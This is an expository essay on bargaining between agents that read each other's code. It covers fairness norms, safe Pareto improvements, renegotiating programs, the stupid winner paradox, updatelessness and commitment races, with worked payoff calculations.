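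A player who always refuses unfair demands will often end up in mutual defection, but always accepting them encourages opponents to make more. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a policy between these two. In his example, a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets a total of 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, which would give the agent 9 and the opponent 14. Yudkowsky argues that the agent should refuse, even though it would get only 8 from mutual defection, because otherwise anyone who could read its code would make only that offer.

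An opponent may also honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the agent considers (12, 12) fair and the opponent considers (11, 13) fair. The agent can safely accept (10, 11), because the opponent gets less than the 12 it would have got by accepting the agent's view. Yudkowsky suggests that each side prepare a descending series of acceptable outcomes, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step leaves both players worse off, the conceding player more so. The two sides settle where their series meet.

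A program can apply the same principle by accepting an unfair demand at random, with a probability low enough to make the demand unprofitable. Suppose Ann insists on (4, 2) and Bob considers equal gains fair. If Bob accepts with probability p and both defect otherwise, Ann expects 1 + 3p. When p is less than 13/21, this is less than the 20/7 she would get by agreeing to equal gains. With p just under 13/21, Ann expects about 2.86 and Bob about 1.62.

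Smaller demands require less frequent refusals:

| Ann demands the outcome of | Bob accepts with probability just under | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.96 | 2.86 | 2.72 |
| Nash product | 0.86 | 2.86 | 2.39 |
| Largest sum | 0.62 | 2.86 | 1.62 |

If Ann won't change her demand, Bob's policy gives him 1.62, less than the 2 he would get by accepting (4, 2) every time. The policy benefits him only if Ann foresees it and submits a different program in response. Both players still do better than if he always refused, which would give each of them 1.

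Bob needs to toss the coin before he submits his program. If the program tossed it while running, Ann's program could not prove that his always cooperates, and would defect every time. He can draw a random number and write it into his code, which then accepts a demand if the number is below the relevant probability. Ann submits her program without seeing his, so she can't take advantage of the result.

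In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets the payoff that the other considers fair for them. Ann would get 20/7, which Bob considers fair for her, and Bob would get 2 instead of 1.62, because Ann considers 2 fair for him. They could achieve this by cooperating independently, Ann about 58% of the time and Bob about 61%. Ann gains nothing by demanding too much under this rule.

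Another commenter objected that she also loses nothing by it. Ann could declare (4.5, 1) to be fair and still get 20/7, while Bob's payoff would fall to 1. An agent that is slightly spiteful, or that breaks ties against the other player, would do that. Even a small penalty for each step away from Bob's idea of fairness gives Ann a reason not to.

Stastny and colleagues prove a limit on all such schemes. Suppose Ann's program comes from an equilibrium that pays (4, 2), and Bob's comes from one that pays (20/7, 20/7). When these programs meet, Bob can't get more than 2, because otherwise he could have profited in the first equilibrium by switching to his program from the second. For the same reason, Ann can't get more than 20/7. The scheme without a penalty reaches this limit. A program that did better against opponents that follow a different fairness rule could not be part of an equilibrium,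 so someone could exploit it.

The size of the penalty should depend on the other players in the population. Yudkowsky pointed out that a few agents who give in can make unfair demands attractive. If one Bob in ten always accepts (4, 2), the others must accept it with a probability below about 0.58, instead of 0.62, to make the demand unattractive. If more than 13 in 21 always accept it, Ann gains from the demand even if all the others refuse. The penalty also depends on Ann's other opportunities. For example, a buyer who gets a lower price but only half as many goods is not penalized if another seller makes the same offer, because the buyer can get the other half there.

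The proposal takes the fair outcome as given. Yudkowsky acknowledged that payoffs have no natural common scale and called the missing rule a "magical" solution that his method assumes. Bob's acceptance probability is a ratio between two of Ann's gains, so it doesn't depend on her units, but the outcome he considers fair may depend on the scale. If his payoffs are doubled, the outcome with equal gains is (3.6, 2.3) in the old units, and he can accept (4, 2) with a probability of up to 0.87. If he instead considers the Nash outcome fair, the limit is 0.72 in any units.

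### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents learn different ideas of fairness. They had in mind companies that each train an AI system to negotiate for them and deploy it without consulting the others. The agents knew each other's payoffs but could not read each other's code. Each could react to the other's earlier moves.

One of the test games was a repeated version of the battle of the sexes. In each round, both players choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects B, equalising them selects S, and maximising the Nash product selects an even mixture of B and S, with average payoffs of (3, 1.5).

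One learning method trained a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare, together with a policy for punishing defectors. The measure was either the sum of payoffs or the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The March 2021 draft gives average payoffs over 40 training runs:

| Norms of two separately trained agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the sum | 3.87 | 0.97 |
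| Both penalise inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mismatched agents never coordinated. Each kept choosing its preferred action, and neither had learned how to respond to an opponent with a different norm.

Disagreement can also arise when nobody specifies a norm. The other method, *learning with opponent-learning awareness*, has each agent account for how its learning affects the other's. Pairs that had trained together earned an average of (2.69, 1.34), but agents from different runs earned only (1.30, 0.70). Each run had settled on always B, always S or alternating. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, agents from different runs still cooperated.

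In a more complex test, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to reach some coins together to collect them, and these coins benefited one player more. The other player could sometimes take a coin alone to reduce the inequality. On a scale where 0 is a failure to cooperate and 1 is the best result under at least one of the norms, pairs of agents with the same norm scored 0.82 and 0.95. Pairs with different norms scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which norm, so a mismatch did not always prevent cooperation. The failures arose partly because agents sometimes mistook behaviour based on another norm for defection and punished it.

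Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow either norm. When such an agent finds that its opponent is following the other norm, it picks a norm again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither norm. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91 when one agent was flexible, depending on which one, and to 0.91 when both were.

These experiments used small neural networks trained for simple games, and the researchers chose the two norms largely because they were easy to train on. The results are evidence that separately trained agents can fail in this way, but they don't show how often current AI systems would.

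Flexibility also has a price that doesn't depend on the learning method. In the draft, the agents for the repeated battle of the sexes first announce which norms they accept. If they have any in common, they follow one of these at random, and otherwise each falls back on its own favourite:

| | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the largest sum** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
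| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The choice between insisting on one norm and staying flexible has the structure of Chicken. Two flexible agents do fairly well, but each would do better by insisting on its favourite norm while the other stays flexible. If both insist, both get nothing. In a game where the players don't care which option they match on, an agent loses nothing by accepting every option.

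Ann and Bob face the same choice if they can each submit a program that accepts only their favourite of two outcomes, (4, 2) and (20/7, 20/7), or one that accepts both. If both programs are flexible and a shared fair coin picks the outcome, Ann gets about 3.43 on average and Bob about 2.43. If only one player insists on their favourite, that player gets it, which is worth 4 to Ann or about 2.86 to Bob. If both insist, each gets 1.

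## Programs that renegotiate after a failed agreement

A program can demand its designer's favourite outcome and still look for a compromise if the opponent refuses. It first works out what the two players' demands would lead to, and if that outcome is bad for both, it tries to replace it with a better one. DiGiovanni and colleagues designed such programs and asked how much each player can be sure of getting from them.

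### Safe Pareto improvements

The idea comes from work on delegation. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, each player tells the representative to play as well as possible. The players can instead agree to restrict the representatives to some of the available strategies, or to have them pursue payoffs different from the players' own. Such a change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves no player worse off, however the representatives would otherwise have played, and sometimes makes a player better off.

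For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would then avoid the damage of fighting.

A safe improvement can succeed where the players would reject any fixed deal. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, so neither sees any benefit in tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by improving the whole game. They give player 2 a third action, "concede", which pays player 1 eight points and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But the players can commit to using it together with a payment. If only player 1 goes straight, for example, player 2 concedes and player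 1 pays back three points. Similar commitments cover the other cases:

| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which changes the scale but not the players' incentives. In both games, a driver does better by going straight if the other swerves with probability above 5/6. If the players treat the two games alike, both do at least as well in the new one, and they don't need to agree on what would have happened in the old one.

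In Ann and Bob's game, the default is mutual defection, so any outcome that gives both players more than 1 is a safe improvement, including (4, 2) and (3, 2.75). Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of choosing between such improvements the *SPI selection problem*.

### How a program renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues give each program two parts. Its *default* is an ordinary program that makes the player's demand. Its *renegotiation function* takes the outcome of the two defaults and returns either the same outcome or one that is at least as good for both players. When player i's program reads the opponent's, it works as follows:

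1. If the opponent's program does not have this two-part form, run the default against it and play the action it returns.
2. Otherwise, work out the outcome *a* that the two defaults produce against each other.
3. Apply both players' renegotiation functions to *a*. If they return the same outcome, play player i's part in it.
4. If they return different outcomes, play player i's part in *a*.

Their example is a scheduling game between two AI assistants, each arranging a meeting for its owner. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot:

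| Choices | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player expects the other's program to yield to an opponent whose code is only "always choose my slot", so each submits that code. Player 1's program chooses slot 1, player 2's chooses slot 2, and both players get 0.

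Now suppose each player uses the same code as a default and adds a renegotiation function that replaces any mismatch with slot 3 for both. Each program recognises the form of the other and finds that the defaults would choose slots 1 and 2. Both functions replace this outcome with slot 3, so both programs choose slot 3 and each player gets 1. If player 2 had submitted the plain default, player 1's program would have chosen slot 1 and both players would have got 0.

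The programs simulate only each other's defaults, which do not renegotiate, so the chain of simulations ends. They need a common format that each can recognise in the other's text. This is less restrictive than CliqueBot's requirement of identical code, because the defaults can differ.

### Why a player would use such a program

If both players add the same renegotiation function, neither can end up worse off than with the defaults alone. But each player chooses a program separately and might worry that willingness to renegotiate will look like weakness.

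DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse this choice using *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player's program is best given that player's possibly mistaken beliefs about the opponent's program. They don't assume a Nash equilibrium, because a failed agreement usually means that a player predicted the other wrongly.

The first result is that a player who makes any program the default of a renegotiating program expects to do at least as well as with the original. If players renegotiate whenever they expect to lose nothing by it, they will all use renegotiating programs. The main assumption is that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. When two programs fail to renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would treat the other's default.

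The proof has two cases. If the programs don't renegotiate, the assumption implies that the player gets the same payoff as before. If they do, the new outcome is at least as good for both players. The player therefore does at least as well against every program they think possible, so the result doesn't depend on how likely they think each one is.

The result doesn't guarantee that the two renegotiation functions will match. In the war example, one country might accept only a lottery based on its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only a fair coin toss. They would then go to war even though both had offered a lottery.

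### Accepting a set of outcomes

To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the two sets overlap, a shared *selection function* picks an outcome on the Pareto frontier of the overlap. If they don't overlap, the programs carry out their defaults.

The players must use the same selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they have no reason to bargain over it. If a function favours player 1, player 2 can respond by naming a smaller set. Any result possible under one function is also possible under another, so players should expect to do equally well under either.

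The guarantee is based on the *Pareto meet minimum*, a pair of payoffs that consists of the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1), (1, 3) and mixtures of the two, so the pair is (1, 1). It serves as a floor. Each player adds to their set every outcome that

- gives the opponent exactly the floor or what they would have got anyway, whichever is higher;
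- gives the player at least the floor and at least what they would have got anyway.

Suppose player 1 would accept only (3, 1) and player 2 only (1, 3). Without an agreement, both get 0. To renegotiate, player 1 also accepts every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 between 1 and 3. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. The two sets overlap only at (1, 1), so the programs choose that outcome, and neither player has offered the other more than 1.

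The outcomes a program adds have to depend on the opponent's program. Suppose the two programs would otherwise agree on (2, 0.8). If player 1's program accepted (1, 1) from every opponent, the selection function might pick that instead, and player 1 would get 1 rather than 2. Under the rule above, player 1 adds only outcomes that give player 1 at least 2 and player 2 exactly 1, which are better for player 2 and no worse for player 1.

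The theorem says that if some player gets less than the floor in a subjective equilibrium, there is another with the same beliefs in which both players make these additions and get at least the floor. It assumes that:

- players can vary their actions continuously, for example by randomising;
- adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the selected one never makes the selection function's choice worse for either;
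- players are certain that nobody will punish the use of these programs;
- players are certain that an opponent's program will respond to the additions either by leaving its own set unchanged or by accepting some of the added outcomes.

The economist Matthew Rabin had already proved a similar guarantee for players who can talk before a game and know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues rely on their assumptions about beliefs instead of requiring that knowledge.

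### Holding out for more

A player may have good reason to refuse any outcome that gives the opponent more than the floor. Suppose player 1 in the scheduling game is deciding whether to accept (2, 2), an even mixture of slots 1 and 2. The numbers in this example are not from a published source. Player 1 believes that, with probability q, player 2's program will accept (3, 1) from an opponent that refuses (2, 2), but will insist on (2, 2) from an opponent that accepts it. With probability 1 − q, player 2's program never accepts (3, 1), and refusing (2, 2) leaves both players at the floor.

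Accepting (2, 2) gives player 1 a payoff of 2. If player 1 thinks player 2 will give in with probability q, refusing has an expected payoff of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is higher than 2 when q is above ½. If both players think the other is more likely than not to give in, both refuse and each gets 1. Each has chosen the best program given their beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with all the assumptions.

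DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen in any non-zero-sum game where the payoffs can vary continuously, the floor is reachable and the players can't both get their best possible payoff. More rounds of renegotiation don't solve the problem, even if every round has to make both players better off. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, each offers only a tiny improvement per round while waiting, and both can finish arbitrarily close to the floor.

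### What the guarantee is worth

The value of the floor depends on what happens when the players fail to agree. The calculations in the rest of this section are not from a published source.

In one game of Chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. The efficient outcomes are (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and the mixtures between them. Each driver's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the floor is (1, 1). If both insist on going straight, renegotiation raises each driver's payoff from −10 to 1.

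A driver could also guarantee 1 by swerving, but would then have no chance of getting 3. With renegotiation, the driver can demand 3 and still get at least 1 if the demand fails. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes the guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded.

The guarantee adds nothing for Ann and Bob. DiGiovanni and colleagues define the floor using all efficient outcomes, including those where one player exploits the other. Ann gets 0 in (0, 5) and Bob gets 0 in (5, 0), and both outcomes are efficient, so the floor is (0, 0), which is worse for both than mutual defection. Nobody can get less than 0 in this game, so the theorem never applies.

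Counting only individually rational outcomes raises the floor, but only to (1, 1), which is what the players get from mutual defection. The individually rational part of the frontier runs from (1, 4.25) through (4, 2) to (4.5, 1), so each player's lowest payoff on it is 1. The floor equals the mutual-defection payoffs in every Prisoner's Dilemma where the players can randomise, because for each player the frontier includes a point where that player gets only P. A failed agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore already gives each player the most they can guarantee, whereas in Chicken it is much worse than conceding.

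Ann and Bob's programs can still renegotiate to a better outcome if both sets include it, but the theorem gives neither player a reason to create that overlap. Suppose Ann at first accepts only (4, 2) and Bob accepts only (20/7, 20/7). With a floor of (1, 1), Ann adds outcomes to her set that leave Bob with exactly 1, and Bob adds outcomes to his that leave Ann with exactly 1. The sets then overlap only at mutual defection, (1, 1).

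The guarantee would be worth more if both players had already ruled out the extreme outcomes. Suppose they consider only targets between (4, 2) and (20/7, 20/7), the range covered by the four bargaining rules, and defect if they can't agree. Then the lowest efficient payoff is 20/7 for Ann and 2 for Bob, so the floor is about (2.86, 2). Each player gets what the other considers fair for them, as under the rule that a commenter proposed to Yudkowsky. But Ann and Bob would already have to settle much of their disagreement to narrow the range this far.

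### Tougher first demands

A safe improvement leaves players no worse off if their defaults stay the same. But players who expect to renegotiate may choose more aggressive defaults, just as insured people may take more risks.

In the game of Chicken above, suppose a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability y. Swerving gives an expected payoff of 1 + y. Without renegotiation, going straight gives 3y − 10(1 − y), which is higher only if y is above 11/12. If renegotiation turns a crash into 1 each, going straight gives 1 + 2y, which is at least as good as swerving for every y and better unless y is 0. The crash no longer deters anyone:

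| | Each driver expects |
|---|---|
| No renegotiation, each swerves with probability 11/12 | 1.92 |
| Renegotiation, each still swerves with probability 11/12 | 1.99 |
| Renegotiation, both always go straight | 1 |

The first row is an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Renegotiation improves on it slightly if the drivers don't change their behaviour, but if both respond by always going straight, they end up worse off than if nobody could renegotiate.

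The improvement that Sauerberg and Oesterheld found for their version of Chicken avoids this problem by changing all the payoffs in proportion. That isn't possible here because the outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 3) are already efficient, so an improvement has to leave them as they are. Any rescaling that keeps both 3 and 1 the same also keeps every other payoff the same, including the −10 for a crash.

DiGiovanni's answer is that players will agree to renegotiate only if doing so doesn't expose them to higher demands. He considers two ways to make this precise:

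- *Participation independence*: an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if the opponent had refused to renegotiate.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse.

The programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues satisfy participation independence. The players choose their defaults without seeing each other's programs, and a program uses the same default whether or not the opponent renegotiates. A driver facing an opponent who always goes straight can't make that opponent swerve by refusing to renegotiate. Refusing only turns a payoff of 1 into a crash, so the driver does better by renegotiating.

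This explains why each driver would take part, but it doesn't prevent the outcome in the last row of the table. If drivers always go straight because they expect to renegotiate, they satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. If they satisfied both, they would swerve as often as before and expect 1.99 each. DiGiovanni writes that some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, but the precise argument for it is less clear. In this example, a driver has no selfish reason to follow it, because the other driver submits a program without seeing how the first driver chose a default.

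The renegotiation stage has a similar weakness. The theorem assumes that an opponent won't become more demanding because of the added outcomes. Lukas Finnveden objected that an opponent might, because the added outcomes give a fallback to anyone who uses the right kind of program. Suppose a driver would accept (2, 2) to avoid a crash, which is worth −10. A driver who refused would lose 12 points if the alternative were the crash, but only 1 point if the opponent's program offered (1, 1) instead. The driver might then refuse (2, 2) and hold out for 3.

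*Update for readers*, a note added to a summary of the work, concedes that the argument against punishment is "pretty questionable" for the programs as defined. It suggests, with little confidence, adding the extra outcomes only if the opponent doesn't become more demanding in response. In a later agenda, DiGiovanni writes that the algorithm "should be reworked" and that a conditional offer appears to solve the problem, though he has not formally confirmed this.

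## When one player can predict or commit better than the other

Ann and Bob differ in how much they gain from cooperating. Players can also differ in how well they predict each other, and the better predictor does not always come out ahead.

### The demand game

Slepnev raised the problem in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, using a bargaining game. Two programs read each other's code, and each names a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount their program named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

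An agent could be designed to do well against its own copy and also maximise its payoff against opponents that ignore it. In this game, it would name 5 against its copy and 1 against the one-line program "return 9", because 1 is the most it can get against that program. An opponent would therefore get 5 by submitting a copy of the agent and 9 by submitting "return 9". The agent is not a best reply to itself, so two copies of it are not a program equilibrium.

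CliqueBot does not have this weakness. A version that names 5 against its copy and 10 against any other program leaves "return 9" with nothing. To do this, it gives up a dollar, which an agent that maximises its payoff against the program it reads will never do.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann can't gain an advantage with a program as simple as "return 9". If her program ignores Bob's code, his best reply is to defect, and she gets at most 1. She needs a program that gives him more for cooperating than for defecting. The numbers in the following example are not from a published source. Suppose Ann's program looks for a proof that Bob's always cooperates. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability 3/5 and defects with probability 2/5. If it doesn't, it always defects. If Bob's program picks the best reply, it always cooperates, because that gives him 1.2 instead of 1. Ann gets 4.4. Now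 suppose the roles are reversed, and Ann's program picks the best reply to Bob's. His program could cooperate with probability 3/10 if hers always cooperates, and always defect if hers doesn't. He would then get 4.1 and she would get 1.2.

### The stupid winner

Slepnev's 2010 list of open problems includes a version he called the "stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligent agents playing the demand game could presumably agree to take 5 each. But a human playing against one of them can demand 9, knowing that the agent will predict this and settle for 1.

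Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a match between a human and an agent that follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. The human can't simulate the agent, but even a vague memory that UDT is good at prediction is enough to justify writing down 9. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reduces the game to its essentials. The numbers must now add up to 3 or less, and the choice that matters is between 1 and 2:

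| | B names 1 | B names 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A names 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **A names 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B predicts A's choice correctly with probability p and picks the best reply to the prediction. If A names 2, A gets 2 when B is right and nothing when B is wrong, so A's expected payoff is 2p. If A names 1, A gets 1 either way. So when p is above ½, A does better by naming 2 and profits from B's predictions.

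Despite the title, this isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a demand of 2 is to give in. Commenters compared it to Chicken, where a driver who visibly can't steer has the advantage. One pointed out that A would do equally well by writing down 2, showing it to B and leaving the room. A benefits because B learns A's choice before making its own. Reading an opponent's code amounts to moving second, which is a disadvantage in this game.

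### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher found a similar problem in a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the version Slepnev used for his proof-searching agent, the predictor runs the agent's code. Drescher's predictor instead relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, while the agent can simulate the predictor in full. If the agent follows UDT, the following happens:

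1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the second box contains $1,000,000.
2. It now treats the prediction as a fixed fact. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can work this out without a simulation, so it leaves the second box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. It would have got $1,000,000 with a decision theory that the predictor could see would take only the second box.

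Slepnev built a formal model in which the predictor and the agent both search for proofs. One uses PA, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that everything PA proves is true. The outcome depends on which of them has the stronger axioms:

- If the predictor uses PA and the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right. It therefore knows that the second box is full exactly if it takes only that box, and it gets $1,000,000.
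- If the predictor uses ZFC with a limit and the agent uses PA, the agent has enough computing power to check the predictor's whole search and learn the result. It takes both boxes, the predictor proves that it will, and the agent gets $1,000.

The agent did better with stronger axioms but worse with more computing power. One could defend its choice in the second case, because PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent has no reason to trust the prediction.

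A reader asked why the agent couldn't choose not to simulate the predictor. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that would handle this case automatically. He wrote that the existing formal versions of UDT "have no concept of 'stop thinking'."

### Is the weaker player a rock?

Vladimir Nesov thought the stupid winner was no paradox. In his view, the problem simply stipulates that the weaker player demands $9, so the agent might as well be facing a rock with "9" painted on it. His argument has two premises:

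1. The weaker player's demand does not depend on the agent's decision.
2. If the demand is 9, the agent can't get more than 1.

So the agent makes no mistake by taking 1. Nesov said the same about Drescher's predictor, which by stipulation expects the agent to take both boxes.

The reader who had been designing the agent questioned the first premise, asking where the program "return 9" came from. If the opponent chose it after reasoning about how the agent behaves, the agent's policy affects whether it meets such a program, so the agent should not give in. If the opponent would have chosen it anyway, refusing can't prevent that choice. The reader could not formalise this argument and was less sure about the second case.

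A calculation, not from a published source, shows how the two cases combine. Suppose a fraction s of opponents always demand 9. The rest demand 9 if the agent's policy is to give in, and 5 if its policy is to refuse. An agent that gives in gets 1 from everyone. An agent that refuses gets nothing from the first group and 5 from the second, or 5(1 − s) on average. Refusing is better as long as fewer than four in five opponents always demand 9.

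Wei Dai later returned to the thread and rejected the first premise, arguing that the weaker player does reason about the agent. It sees that the agent will simulate it, treat its demand as fixed and choose the best reply, so it should demand 9. It would still demand 9 if the agent happened to name 5 in this match, but its demand would be different if the agent used a different decision procedure. As currently formulated, UDT doesn't count this as dependence on the agent's decision. Drescher had already argued in the original thread that UDT's definition couldn't settle whether it should count, because that was the question in dispute.

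### Refusing to update on a calculation

Wei Dai's diagnosis suggests that the agent should be *logically updateless*, choosing a policy without taking account of what it has computed about its opponent. Ordinary updatelessness excludes only the agent's observations from that choice.

In a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and an artificial agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher can predict the agent perfectly from its code and releases the virus only if the agent would pay. If the agent decides only after the release, it will pay because that is the smaller loss, so the researcher releases the virus. An agent that chooses its policy in advance refuses to pay, so the researcher never releases it.

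The demand game is different if the opponent's code is part of the problem from the start. The agent can then deduce the 9 from what it already knows, so it has no observation to disregard. To be updateless about the 9, the agent must assign probabilities to statements that it could settle by calculation. It must also consider what would happen if a false statement were true, for example if "return 9" returned 5. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no fully satisfactory account of such *logical counterfactuals* existed.

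The agent must also decide how much to compute before it fixes its policy. If it computes very little, it may commit to a foolish policy based on poor guesses about its opponents, but if it computes a lot, it may learn before committing that the opponent will demand 9. Wei Dai called logical updatelessness the seemingly obvious remedy, but wrote that how to achieve it without causing other problems was still an open question.

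An agent can't always solve the problem by rewriting itself. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher copied the agent's original code before the agent could change it. An agent that follows causal decision theory believes its choice now can't affect what the researcher concludes from the old code. If it expects blackmail anyway, it would rather remain able to pay. It would even spend $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse, since refusing would cost it at least $50 million more than paying.

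### A few causal agents among many updateless ones

The stupid winner benefits from being easy to predict, but agents can also benefit when nobody can identify them. Wei Dai describes such a case in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Most agents in a population are updateless, and a few follow causal decision theory. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which kind of opponent they face.

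The numbers here are not from a published source. Take the symmetric payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose 90% of the agents are updateless. If the updateless agents all cooperate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they all defected, each would get 1, so cooperating is better. The causal agents defect and expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. As long as the updateless agents cooperate, the causal agents always expect 1 point more than they do. The updateless agents should still cooperate if they make up more than a third of the population.

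A causal agent in this population has good reason not to become updateless or even hand its decisions to an updateless agent. Wei Dai asks how anyone can know they aren't in the same position. He thinks the case makes it harder to present UDT as a clear advance, though he doesn't conclude that UDT is wrong.

One commenter replied that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that their choices are linked to yours. Another argued that the result depends more on group size than on decision theory, because if two groups each coordinate to maximise their own average payoff, the larger will cooperate and the smaller will defect. Wei Dai answered that the situation isn't symmetric, because a lone updateless agent among causal agents gains nothing. Causal agents defect whether their group is large or small, while updateless agents cooperate only when there are enough of them.

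If the agents could read each other's code, the updateless ones could choose to cooperate only with each other, and the causal agents would lose their advantage. In the demand game, by contrast, readable code causes the problem.

### No theory does best against every opponent

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied to Wei Dai that no decision theory can avoid losing in some of these cases. Her argument uses Chicken:

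1. Against a rock that always goes straight, any sensible decision theory swerves.
2. Suppose an ideal theory X gives a unique outcome in every game. When X plays Chicken against X, the outcome must treat both players alike, for example by tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves.
3. The rock always gets the best payoff against X, while X against X gets it at most half the time.

The rock therefore does better than the ideal theory against the same opponent. The same happens in the demand game, where "return 9" earns 9 against an agent that earns only 5 against its own copy. The argument depends on its first step, because an agent that sometimes crashes on purpose could make the rock's strategy unprofitable. However, that agent would do worse against real rocks. Which policy is better depends on how common the agent expects each kind of opponent to be.

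Kosoy concludes that the outcome must depend on the agents' *priors*, the probabilities they start with. The more weight a learning agent's prior gives an environment, the better the agent does there, and no prior is best in every environment.

Her own proposal is a kind of haggling between learning agents. Each agent first demands its best possible payoff, then gradually lowers its demand until the agents' demands are compatible. She first claimed that such agents always reach the Pareto frontier, but then corrected this. Two agents reach it if they take about the same time to go from their highest demand to the payoff they can guarantee. If their speeds are very different, one may give up and play safe, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma both then defect.

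A simplified version for Ann and Bob, which is not from a published source, shows how much the speeds matter. Both players start by demanding 5 and lower their demands at a steady rate towards 1:

| Ann lowers her demand | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as Bob | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Half as fast | 3.64 | 2.27 |
| A tenth as fast | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, Bob's demand reaches 1 while Ann still wants 4.6, which is more than she could get even if he accepted 1. Bob can guarantee himself 1 by defecting, so he does, and Ann can do no better than defect too.

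The player who lowers their demands more slowly gets more, unless they are too slow. If the agents can learn how fast to do this, Kosoy expects the choice to resemble Chicken, where the slow agents are the drivers who go straight. The agents would then be in dispute over speeds instead of outcomes. Wei Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy thought it was too much to expect a unique correct prior.

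### The race to commit first

If a stubborn program can make others give in, each player has a reason to commit to one before learning what the other has done. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) is the main statement of this danger. It concerns "consequentialists", defined narrowly as agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care how the available options came about. Such agents are "cowards", because they give in to any credible threat, and "bullies", because they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

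An agent commits first, in the sense used here, if it commits before learning, by observation or reasoning, what the other agent has committed to. Two players can therefore race to commit first even when they submit their programs at the same moment. Ann and Bob can each stop thinking about the other early and settle on a demand, hoping that the other will think for longer, predict the demand and adjust to it.

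Agents would do better as a group if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each agent gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. Becoming updateless doesn't remove this incentive to commit early, because it amounts to making many commitments at once, based on what the agent believes at that moment.

The worst outcomes occur when both sides commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. Similarly, if Ann punishes departures from the Nash outcome and Bob punishes departures from the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, both defect and get 1, although the two outcomes differ by less than a quarter of a point for each player.

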